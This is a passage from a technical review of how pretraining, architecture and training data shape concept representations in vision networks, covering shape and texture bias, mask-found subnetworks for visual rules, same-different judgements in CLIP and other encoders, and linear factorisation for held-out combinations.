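Lovering and Pavlick report a clear benefit of pretraining only for grounding, and possibly a smaller one in the analysis of layers. On reuse, modularity and causal use, the pretrained encoders were not clearly better than the networks trained from scratch. This does not show that the architecture is responsible for the concept structure, because both groups had been trained.

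The from-scratch networks had a large advantage because they were trained on 18,000 labelled drawings, and naming the classes required exactly the three concepts that the probes later tested. The pretrained encoders matched them without any training on these drawings.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, provide evidence of how much the choice of training task matters. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on drawings whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, teaching each network to name only one of the three. Compared with before training, a linear probe read the trained concept better, unless it had already read it perfectly, and read the other two less well, though still above chance. If Lovering and Pavlick had trained their networks to name only the layout, the shape probe might have done much worse.

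Hermann and Lampinen also tested untrained networks, which Lovering and Pavlick left out. Each concept had seven values, so chance was 14.3%, and colour, shape and texture were all readable above that level. In the untrained ResNet-50, colour was perfectly readable, shape less so, and texture least. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed a large version of another. Either letter could be read with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, where chance was 4.3%. Accuracy was about 25% for an untrained ResNet-50, so architecture also affects how readable a concept is before training.

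The effect of the starting point lasted through training. Networks trained on one of the three concepts represented the images more like an untrained network than like a network trained on a different concept. An untrained ResNet might therefore have done fairly well on some of Lovering and Pavlick's tests, though it is unknown how close it would have come to the 75% on unseen classes.

### Preferences for shape, colour and texture

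The grounding result needs similar care because the networks differed in which layers could change during training. Every layer of a from-scratch network can adapt to a colour that predicts the class, whereas only the final linear layer can adapt when the encoder is frozen. Part of the apparent preference for shape could therefore come from freezing the weights.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks from scratch on data where two concepts predicted the label equally well. When the concepts were shape and colour, colour became almost perfectly readable from AlexNet, and shape became less readable in some layers than it had been before training. When they were shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured concept was the one that had been more readable before training.

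*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) also found a strong preference for colour in each of several architectures trained on dSprites images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label.

Testing a frozen, untrained ResNet would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of freezing. A linear readout on its random layers would probably rely on colour, because colour is so easy to read from them. If so, the frozen pretrained encoders' better scores would be due to pretraining rather than freezing.

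Earlier work on ImageNet classifiers supports that interpretation. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. They gave Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, a picture of one object, a picture of a second with the same shape but a different colour, and a picture of a third with the same colour but a different shape. They then checked whether the second or third had an embedding closer to the first. The object of the same shape was closer in 68% of cases with photographs from a psychology laboratory and in 97% with pictures from the web. The preference for shape varied greatly in strength between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so one pretrained ResNet may not be typical of its design.

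A preference for shape over colour does not imply a preference for shape over texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested shape against texture with images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The networks in this study recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, so they could prefer texture to shape without relying much on colour.

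Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for recognising objects. The share of shape choices rose to 81%, so the architecture does not determine the preference.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that much smaller changes to the training images also had a large effect. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, which often cut off an object's outline. Larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised a ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 19.5% to 62.2%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the architecture or the training objective had smaller effects.

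Hermann and colleagues also found more shape information in the later layers than the networks' classifications reflected. A network can therefore represent shape and still classify images by texture. *Shape or Texture* (2021) followed a ResNet-50 through ImageNet training and found that, over time, more embedding dimensions encoded shape and fewer encoded texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the texture bias itself. It points out that the images with conflicting cues spread the texture across the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. The human participants also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

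Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Pieces shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Pieces shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
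| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The finer shuffling, which breaks up the parts of an object, hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing the object's texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this dependence in the same architecture.

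The CLIP transformer came closest to the human results. Burgert and colleagues attribute this to training with language, but CLIP was also trained on different images. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, and it resembles some of the image changes used in modern training, which may help networks trained with those changes.

Both sides of the dispute agree that ImageNet networks depend little on colour, as Lovering and Pavlick's result would suggest. This may be because objects such as cars appear in many colours in the photographs, so colour alone is a poor guide to their class. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of image, the networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A preference for shape over colour therefore seems to result from pretraining on particular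 kinds of image rather than from pretraining in general.

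## Separate subnetworks for the parts of a visual rule

Lovering and Pavlick tested modularity by removing concepts from embeddings. A network could also be modular in its weights, with different subsets of the weights, or subnetworks, computing different parts of a task. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for such subnetworks in networks that had learned two-part visual rules. They use the term structural compositionality for breaking a task into parts and computing each part in its own subnetwork. A network without structural compositionality might instead compare each image with a template of the whole rule.

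Structural compositionality is different from success on held-out combinations. A system that represents colour and shape separately could still call a blue circle red if blue was very rare in its training data. Lepori and colleagues therefore examined how the networks were organised and did not hold out any combinations.

### The odd-one-out task

In each question, the network is given four images and has to pick the one that breaks a rule. Under the rule "inside and in contact", three images show one shape inside another and touching it. The fourth meets only one of these conditions or neither.

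Lepori and colleagues made three rules by pairing the parts inside, contact and number: Inside-Contact, Inside-Number and Number-Contact. When a rule includes number, all the images in a question that follow the rule contain the same number of shapes, and an image with a different number breaks that part of the rule. The number changes from question to question.

They trained ResNet-50, a wider version called Wide ResNet-50, and a vision transformer from scratch on each rule. A small two-layer network on top of each model produced the final embeddings. The image whose embedding was least similar to the other three counted as the model's answer, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

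### Finding a subnetwork and removing it

To find a subnetwork, Lepori and colleagues froze the trained weights and learned a binary mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had introduced learned masks to link weights to functions in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They found different subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both, but common networks failed to reuse subnetworks across related problems.

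A mask is hard to train directly because each entry is either 0 or 1. Lepori and colleagues therefore gave each weight a trainable number s and multiplied the weight by σ(βs), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training minimised

L(w ⊙ σ(βs)) + λ Σ σ(βs)

Here L is the error on one part of the rule, w stands for the frozen weights, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The second term penalises large subnetworks. Raising β during training pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1. When β is 1, weights with s = 0.05 and s = −0.05 have multipliers of 0.51 and 0.49, respectively. When β reaches 200, the multipliers are almost exactly 1 and 0.

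For the Inside-Contact rule, the full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole rule.
2. Learn a mask on questions where only "inside" matters and contact varies freely.
3. Test the resulting subnetwork on questions that depend on "inside" and on questions that depend on "contact".
4. Remove the subnetwork from the full network and test what remains on the same questions.

In each test question, three images follow the whole rule and the fourth breaks only one part. A network that can detect "inside" but not "contact" should therefore succeed when the fourth image breaks "inside" and guess when it breaks "contact". The invented accuracies below illustrate the results the procedure should give for a modular network and for an entangled one, where the same weights compute both parts.

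| | "Inside" questions | "Contact" questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular: full network | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Modular: "inside" subnetwork alone | 95% | 30% | +65 |
| Modular: "inside" subnetwork removed | 35% | 90% | −55 |
| Entangled: full network | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Entangled: "inside" subnetwork alone | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Entangled: "inside" subnetwork removed | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure for the other part of each rule. For each architecture and rule, they trained three networks from different random starting weights, and they learned three masks for each part in each network.

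### Results for ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50

Lepori and colleagues required 90% accuracy on the whole rule before they looked for subnetworks, and no vision transformer reached it. They tried 6 and 12 layers and several training settings, but the best scores were 86% on Number-Contact, 54% on Inside-Number and 46% on Inside-Contact. The experiment therefore compares only two closely related convolutional designs and gives no evidence about how transformers divide up a rule.

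Almost all the ResNets scored above 99%, although one ResNet-50 reached only 75.9% on Inside-Contact. For every rule and both architectures, their subnetworks did significantly better on the part they were trained for than on the other part. The removal test gave weaker results. The table shows whether removing a subnetwork hurt performance on its own part significantly more than on the other part (p < 0.05).

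| Rule | Part removed | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | Inside | No | No |
| Inside-Contact | Contact | No | Yes |
| Inside-Number | Inside | Yes | No |
| Inside-Number | Number | Yes | No |
| Number-Contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| Number-Contact | Number | No | No |

Lepori and colleagues consider the Wide ResNet-50 results broadly similar to those of ResNet-50. The direction of the differences supports this, but only removing "contact" from Number-Contact had a significant effect in both architectures. Each condition had three networks, so a missing effect may be due to chance, and the significant results are also rough estimates.

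In ResNet-50, they suggest that a small, modular subnetwork computes "contact" in the Number-Contact rule, while the computation of "number" is more spread out. But in two of the three networks, the "contact" subnetworks held between 31% and 42% of the weights that could be masked, and the "number" subnetworks held less than 3%. Removing so few weights may have had little effect because other weights could also compute number. Such redundancy can be mistaken for a lack of modularity, as in the ablations of embeddings.

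The choice of mask settings favoured modular results. For each trained network and part, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings and kept the one with the largest removal effect on a separate set of validation questions. The settings differed partly in which layers the mask could change. In 16 of 18 cases for ResNet-50, the best setting left at least the first two of the four stages unchanged. The separate subnetworks therefore shared most of their early processing.

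Lepori and colleagues also measured overlap between masks in one ResNet-50 trained on Inside-Number, dividing the number of weights that two masks shared by the number that either mask kept. The three "inside" masks were nearly identical, with overlaps of at least 0.96 in every layer. The "number" masks agreed much less, with overlaps from 0.13 to 0.52. To compare the two parts, the researchers used only the weights that all three masks for a part had kept, and found overlaps between 0.03 and 0.12 in the convolutional layers. Random masks of the original sizes would have an overlap of about 0.1, so the masks for the two parts did not share notably more weights than expected by chance, and there is little sign that they shared fewer.

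### The same masks on random networks

Learning a mask is itself a form of training, so it can select a combination of weights that performs the task even when every weight is random. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues ran the same procedure on ResNet-50s with random weights.

In the random networks, the masks found subnetworks that were better at one part of a rule than the other. The subnetworks from trained ResNet-50s did not differ significantly from these in any of the six cases. A subnetwork that computes only "inside" is therefore weak evidence that the original network had a separate part for "inside", since the mask may have created that part.

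The removal test is more informative. In the random networks, removing a subnetwork left accuracy at chance on both kinds of question. The trained networks differed significantly from this pattern for both parts of Inside-Number and for "contact" in Number-Contact, but not for either part of Inside-Contact or for "number" in Number-Contact. These are the same three cases in which the ResNet-50 removal effect was not significant.

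This overlap is unsurprising because a random network has not learned the rule and probably has little accuracy to lose. The control shows that the mask procedure does not produce the removal effect by itself. It is a weaker test of whether the trained networks are unusually modular, especially since the random networks used mask settings chosen for the trained ones. Still, the three positive cases show that training on a task can give a convolutional network partly separate subnetworks without pretraining.

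### Pretraining on the study's own images

Lepori and colleagues also asked whether pretraining makes a network more modular. They pretrained ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains the network to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same image. The alterations included flips, rotations and colour changes. The researchers then trained all the pretrained network's weights on each rule and repeated the search for subnetworks.

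Pretraining had no clear effect on modularity in vision. The pretrained networks learned all three rules with at least 99.5% accuracy, but their subnetworks were not consistently more separate than those of the networks trained from scratch.

In language, pretraining did help. The researchers tested BERT-Small, a text network with four layers, on rules about grammatical agreement, such as a singular subject taking a singular verb. When they started from publicly available pretrained weights rather than random ones, removing a subnetwork affected its own part of the rule more selectively, and the results varied less with the random starting point of the search.

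The vision result provides little evidence about encoders such as CLIP and DINO. SimCLR pretraining used only images from the training sets for the three rules, so it added a new objective but no new kinds of image. The from-scratch networks were already trained with labels that rewarded attention to the concepts tested, as in Lovering and Pavlick's study. Pretraining on varied photographs might have supplied useful information that the drawings lacked.

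The difference between vision and language is also hard to interpret. BERT-Small was pretrained on general text before it was trained on the grammatical rules, but the vision network had no comparable general training. The data, objective and architecture all differed, so any of them could explain why pretraining helped only in language. A transformer pretrained on photographs would have been a better comparison, particularly if pretraining had enabled it to learn the rules that transformers trained from scratch could not.

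### Circuits in large pretrained encoders

More recent studies have searched large pretrained encoders for circuits, the components or connections that produce a particular output. Finding a circuit in a pretrained encoder does not show that it depends on pretraining, and most of these studies look for the circuits behind whole classes, not the parts of a rule.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for class circuits in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They paired each photograph with a copy in which software had painted over the main object. For each connection between the network's components, they replaced the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the copy. If the score for the correct class barely changed, they left that connection out of the circuit. The resulting circuits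 used a small fraction of the network's connections and largely preserved its classifications.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used learned masks to select units and attention components, rather than weights, in DeiT-III, another vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of components that still reproduced the full network's decisions when every other component was set to its average activation. The circuits contained 15% of the components on average. The circuits for different classes were far from separate, since about 2.7% of all components appeared in at least 90% of them, roughly 14 times the share expected from random circuits of the same sizes.

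Zhang trained the masks to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its errors. A mask trained to give the correct label can correct the network's mistakes, so the resulting circuit may follow a rule that the network doesn't use. As a further check, Zhang deleted 70% of the network's weights and then restored some of them. Restoring weights inside a class's circuit repaired most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere.

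Circuits that share many units can still separate different kinds of information. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tried to separate content from style in the embeddings of pretrained encoders. They repainted photographs in the styles of many paintings, so that each test image shared its scene with 99 others and its style with a different 99. They divided the embedding into a content part and a style part, and checked which images were closest in each.

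Dividing the individual units of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, into a style part and a content part barely separated style from content. Images of the same style were only 1.1 times as common among the nearest neighbours in the style part as in the content part. When Saha and colleagues mixed the units with a learned linear transformation before dividing them, this ratio rose to 16.1, and the corresponding ratio for content rose from 1.0 to 5.3. When they shuffled the content and style labels before learning the transformation, both ratios fell back to about 1, so the flexibility of the method does not explain the result.

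The same method worked for several other designs, including VGG convolutional networks, but it gave weak results for style on the ResNets. Architecture may therefore affect how easily the parts separate, although the encoders also differed in their training. Saha and colleagues measured only which images were close together. They did not test whether an encoder without the content part would fail to recognise objects but still judge texture as before. That test would be the closest equivalent of the removal test on the odd-one-out rules.

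*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features in DINOv2 and CLIP that respond to lines at different angles and combine into curve detectors. It also describes a feature for the bottom of the image and a feature for objects that combine into one for the background at the bottom. These circuits resemble those in a standard vision transformer, so they do not seem to depend on one pretraining objective. The examples are closer to the parts of a visual rule than class circuits are, but they do not show whether one part of a rule would still work if another were removed.

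## Judging whether two objects are the same

The odd-one-out experiments included no pretrained transformers, and the vision transformers trained from scratch never learned the rules. Research on judging whether two objects are the same compares pretrained and from-scratch networks of both architectures on one task.

"Same" is an abstract relation because it does not depend on which objects are shown. A pair of identical mugs and a pair of identical squiggles both count as "same", although the images have little else in common. A network can therefore memorise its training images and still fail on new objects.

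Representing each object's properties separately is not enough either. Suppose an embedding gives the left object's colour as a and the right object's as b, with 0 for red and 1 for blue. A linear readout computes w₁a + w₂b + c. The scores of the two "same" images, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two "different" images, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The readout therefore cannot score both "same" images above both "different" ones. The network needs a non-linear step before the readout that compares the two colours.

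### Two architectures with three starting points

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer with 16-pixel patches. Each network started from random weights, from supervised ImageNet pretraining or from CLIP. The researchers used four types of object:

- Squiggles: random closed curves
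- Alphanumeric: handwritten characters
- Shapes: shapes with colours and textures
- Naturalistic: photographs of real objects

Each type had 1,200 objects for training, 300 for validation and 100 for testing. Each image showed two objects at random positions on a white background, and "same" objects matched pixel for pixel. For each type, the networks trained on 6,400 images, half of which showed "same" pairs.

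The researchers added a linear classifier to each network and fine-tuned all the weights, including the pretrained ones. They chose the training settings by validation accuracy on the type of object used for training, then ran five repetitions. The table gives median accuracy (%) on new objects of that type, where chance is 50%.

| Network | Squiggles | Alphanumeric | Shapes | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
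| ResNet-50, from scratch | 49.8 | 69.2 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.8 | 83.7 | 94.4 | 90.5 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 97.7 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| ViT-B/16, from scratch | 51.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 76.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 95.4 | 97.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 99.6 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 |

Trained from scratch, the two architectures had similar averages, 70.5% for the ResNet and 69.0% for the transformer. ImageNet pretraining raised the ResNet's average by 18 points and the transformer's by 29, which put the transformer well ahead. With CLIP pretraining, both were close to the maximum and the gap shrank to about 2 points.

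In the ImageNet comparison, however, the transformer had the advantage of more parameters (86 million to the ResNet's 23 million) and more pretraining images (about 14 million to 1.3 million). Tartaglini and colleagues therefore added two networks. DeiT-S, a transformer with about the same size and number of pretraining images as the ResNet, averaged 4.3 points more than the ResNet. ViT-B/16 averaged 3.8 points more than ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of similar size pretrained on the larger ImageNet. The original gap was almost 10 points, so architecture seems to account for less than half of it.

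### Transfer to new types of object

A harder test uses object types that were absent from fine-tuning. In the next table, each column names the type used for fine-tuning, and each figure is the average accuracy (%) on the other three types.

| Network | Squiggles | Alphanumeric | Shapes | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 49.2 | 56.9 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 63.0 |
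| ResNet-50, CLIP | 83.9 | 88.9 | 76.7 | 67.6 |
| ViT-B/16, from scratch | 52.2 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 61.3 | 61.4 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 97.8 | 82.0 | 68.5 | 72.6 |

ImageNet pretraining helped much less here. It raised the ResNet's overall average by only 3 points, and all four ImageNet networks, including DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-B, averaged between 60% and 64%. CLIP pretraining raised the average to about 80% for both architectures. With CLIP, the transformer was 14 points ahead of the ResNet after fine-tuning on Squiggles, but the ResNet was ahead after fine-tuning on Alphanumeric and Shapes.

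Squiggles may work so well because they have no colour or texture to compare. Tartaglini and colleagues tested the networks trained on Shapes with pairs that matched in only some properties. The from-scratch transformer answered "same" for 86% of pairs that matched only in colour and 15% of those that matched only in shape, so it had mostly learned to compare colours. The CLIP transformer answered "same" for only 12% of pairs that matched only in colour, but for 89% of those that matched in both colour and texture. After fine-tuning on plain grey shapes instead, it answered "same" for only 2% of the pairs that matched in colour and texture. Pretraining reduced the preference for colour, but the fine-tuning images still determined what the network compared.

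Some of the poor transfer comes from a badly placed threshold between "same" and "different". After fine-tuning on Shapes, the CLIP transformer classified only 55.4% of the Alphanumeric images correctly, but it scored a random "same" image higher than a random "different" image 91% of the time.

Even the best combination, a CLIP transformer fine-tuned on Squiggles, did not always generalize. One of the five such models transferred much worse than the others, although only the order of the training images differed. The successful models had not learned exact equality either. When the "different" pairs of characters were mirror images, median accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6%.

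Architecture and pretraining interacted most clearly on realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table. Each object had its own rotation, so two copies no longer matched pixel for pixel. Without further training, CLIP transformers reached median accuracies of 80% to 90%. The CLIP ResNets failed to transfer consistently, and the ImageNet transformers transferred only partly, after fine-tuning on Shapes or Naturalistic. Success on this test therefore seems to require both a transformer and something that CLIP pretraining provides.

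### Linear probes on frozen CLIP embeddings

Tartaglini and colleagues fitted linear probes to the embeddings of CLIP models that had not been fine-tuned. On new objects of the same type, the transformer's probes reached accuracies of 81.9% for Squiggles, 94.4% for Alphanumeric, 99.9% for Shapes and 100% for Naturalistic. The ResNet's probes reached between 62.4% and 85.6%. Since a linear probe cannot compare two separately represented objects, the frozen transformer must already combine information about them in some non-linear way.

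The probes mostly transferred poorly between types, though. A probe trained on Shapes scored 90.4% on Naturalistic, and one trained on Naturalistic scored 70.6% on Shapes, but no other transfer exceeded 59% for the transformer. A shifted threshold may again explain part of this. Still, the frozen embeddings do not seem to represent "same" in the same way for squiggles, characters and photographs. Most of the generalization came from fine-tuning, which worked far better from CLIP's weights than from random ones. Without similar probes on ImageNet and untrained encoders, it is unclear how much of the probes' success is due to CLIP pretraining.

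### Comparing features within and between objects

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how fine-tuned transformers compare objects. They combined 16 shapes with 16 colours and placed each object within exactly four patches. Besides the basic task with two objects, they used a matching task with two pairs. The correct answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both, so the network has to judge each pair and then compare the two judgements.

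Lepori and colleagues measured how much attention went from an object's patches to other patches of the same object and how much went elsewhere. In the fine-tuned CLIP transformer, attention within objects dominated the first six of the 12 layers, and attention between the two objects peaked in the seventh. In the matching task, attention between the pairs peaked later still. They call the earlier, within-object part of this process the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage.

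The from-scratch transformer had almost no heads that kept attention within an object, and it showed no clear change from one stage to the next. The two stages were present in DINOv2, the successor to DINO, and less distinctly in a supervised ImageNet transformer. They were absent in DINO and in MAE, a self-supervised transformer trained to reconstruct hidden patches. (A related question is whether an encoder represents which patches belong to one object, and *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) also reports a weaker result for MAE.)

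Attention shows where information can travel, but not what the network does with it. Lepori and colleagues therefore changed the representations directly:

1. They learned which part of an object's representation carried its colour.
2. They replaced that part with the corresponding part from an object in another image.
3. They checked whether the answer changed as it should, for example from "different" to "same" when a blue circle beside a red one received the colour red.

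In the early layers of CLIP, the exchange worked for colour and shape separately. Using the colour or shape of an irrelevant object did not have the same effect. The exchange also worked well in DINOv2, but less well in the other networks. The CLIP result is better evidence of causal use than Lovering and Pavlick found with ablation, where the class readout kept using a concept after its apparent removal. However, the networks here had been fine-tuned on a task that required comparing colour and shape.

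The comparison was partly abstract. When the researchers gave both objects the same artificial colour, made by adding the representations of two real ones, CLIP often treated them as matching. The test failed with random vectors. In the matching task, adding a single vector for "different" to the representation of an identical pair could make the network judge the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. This worked in CLIP and DINOv2, but much less well in the ImageNet transformer, DINO and MAE.

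### Held-out combinations and networks without pretraining

Lepori and colleagues also trained the networks on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, then tested them on held-out combinations. The table also shows accuracy on realistic images for networks fine-tuned on all 256 combinations.

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Two objects, held-out combinations | Matching task, held-out combinations | Realistic images |
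|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 98.5% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 98.5% | 94.7% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 95.7% | 84.0% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 94.7% | 85.2% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | 94.9% | 85.3% | 52.4% |
| None | 0 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% |

The from-scratch network scored only 77.3% on its own training images in the basic task and was at chance in the matching task. It had failed to learn the relation, so the new combinations were not its main problem. DINO and MAE did well on the basic task without clear stages, so the stages are not necessary for a good score on simple images.

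The same architecture could learn both tasks without pretraining when Lepori and colleagues added extra training objectives. One encouraged separate representations of shape and colour, and the other encouraged attention first within objects and then between them. In the basic task, the first objective raised accuracy on held-out combinations from 76.0% to 86.1%, and the second raised it to 92.3%. The matching task needed both, which together raised accuracy from 50.0% to 77.4%.

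These results show that the transformer can represent the relation without pretraining. But the additional objectives used each object's shape, colour and patch locations, which "same" and "different" labels do not provide. Pretraining may make up for the lack of such information by giving the network useful object representations from the start.

### A frozen encoder with random weights

In the fine-tuning experiments, the encoder could adapt to the task. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, kept the encoder frozen and compared pretrained weights with random ones. Their networks saw a sequence of images and judged whether two of them matched in category, identity or position. The images showed 64 objects from eight categories on natural backgrounds, often from different angles. A CLIP ResNet-50 processed each image, and a trainable memory network compared the outputs.

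The networks reached 77.1% accuracy on new views of the objects with the pretrained encoder and 59.6% with a randomly weighted one, where chance was 50%. On a separate set of images that people also judged, accuracy was 70.6% with the pretrained encoder and 51.6% with the random one. Both encoders had the same architecture, so pretraining accounts for the difference. However, all six repetitions used the same random encoder, and another might have done somewhat better.

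Bai and colleagues also measured how closely the networks' responses to individual trials agreed with people's. With the random encoder, the correlation was zero for category and identity but 0.10 for position, compared with 0.38 with the pretrained encoder. A convolutional network preserves spatial information whatever its weights are, which may explain the small remaining agreement on position.

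The result is compatible with the face detection in untrained AlexNet, because that classifier only had to separate faces from other objects, whereas these networks had to recognise an object after its background and angle had changed. The random encoder was not trained on the task, so the comparison does not show how well an encoder trained on it from scratch would have done.

### Separating the effects of data and objective

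Tartaglini and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for CLIP's advantage over ImageNet pretraining: more images, more varied images, and captions, which may contain phrases such as "same" or "two of". More training on the task can make up some of the difference. They report that an ImageNet transformer transferred well only after training on at least 25,600 images of squiggles, four times the usual number, with at least 1,024 different squiggles.

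Lepori and colleagues think the amount of pretraining data matters more than the objective, because the clearest stages appeared in CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so captions are not necessary for comparing drawn objects. But the amount of data does not explain every result. When trained on all the combinations, MAE scored 93.4% in the matching task and the supervised transformer 89.3%, although MAE had seen less than a tenth as many images in pretraining. Captions may matter for realistic images, on which DINOv2 failed, but CLIP was also trained on almost three times as many images as DINOv2.

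Controlled experiments on other tasks give some guidance. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same images with matched settings. The two models performed similarly on general recognition and robustness tests, but CLIP was better at distinguishing similar classes, such as car models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models and supervised classifiers on the same mixtures of image styles. More varied mixtures made both more robust. CLIP kept a slight advantage, which was larger on new combinations of object class and style. Varied data therefore helps with either training objective, and captions may help further.

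Training a CLIP model on captions that state a relation does not necessarily make it learn that relation. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true relation between objects. Even when every caption did, the models performed at chance when matching images to captions that differed only in "left" and "right". This is evidence against the simple explanation that CLIP fails to learn relations because captions rarely state them. However, the models were trained on far fewer images than the original CLIP, and fine-tuning might have brought out information that the matching test missed.

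## How the variety of training combinations shapes networks trained from scratch

In the earlier experiments, networks were trained from scratch on either every combination of concepts, as in Lovering and Pavlick's study, or one fixed share of them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of training images, the number of values per concept and the number of combinations. They then tested the networks on held-out combinations and checked whether the embeddings had an additive structure.

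### Linear factorisation

An encoder has linear factorisation if each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept value. For colour and shape, this means

u<sub>blue square</sub> = u<sub>blue</sub> + u<sub>square</sub>

and the vector for "blue" is the same in a blue circle. Suppose an encoder gives these embeddings:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 2) |
| Blue | (1, 4, 0) | ? |

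If the encoder factorises, the missing embedding must be the blue circle plus the step from circle to square:

(1, 4, 0) + (3, 1, 2) − (2, 1, 0) = (2, 4, 2)

One set of vectors that produces all four embeddings is red (1, 0, 0), blue (0, 3, 0), circle (1, 1, 0) and square (2, 1, 2). A colour probe fitted on the three known combinations could put its boundary at 2.5 on the second coordinate, halfway between the red and blue embeddings, and would then classify the blue square correctly.

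Suppose a second encoder produces the same first three embeddings but places the blue square at (4, 2, 3). The prediction is wrong by (2, −2, 1), and the same probe classifies the blue square as red because 2 is less than 2.5. A probe fitted on all four combinations could place its boundary at 1.5 and make no errors. Colour is therefore linearly readable from both encoders, but the probe fitted on three combinations classifies the held-out one correctly only with the first encoder.

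Real embeddings factorise only approximately. To measure how closely, Uselis and colleagues calculated

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − s(x)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − m‖²

where f(x) is the embedding of image x, s(x) is the sum of the vectors for its concept values, and m is the average embedding. A value of 1 means perfect factorisation. With the best-fitting vectors, the second encoder in the example scores 0.87, although the probe fails on it. A fairly high R² does not guarantee success on every held-out combination.

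### A grid of seen and unseen combinations

Uselis and colleagues took n values of each of two concepts and showed the network k combinations for each value. With n = 4 and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | Training | Training | Test | Test |
| Colour 2 | Test | Training | Training | Test |
| Colour 3 | Test | Test | Training | Training |
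| Colour 4 | Training | Test | Test | Training |

Each colour and each shape appears equally often in training. Other properties, such as position, vary freely and have no labels.

The concept pairs included size and orientation in dSprites, size and object colour in 3D Shapes, animal and background in PUG-Animal, and digit and colour in a set of coloured handwritten digits. The researchers also made FSprites, a set of irregular outlines without symmetries. In each case they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with two linear classifiers on its embedding, one for each concept. From each training run, they kept the version of the network that did best on the held-out combinations, so the scores are what the networks could achieve under favourable conditions.

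### More images against more combinations

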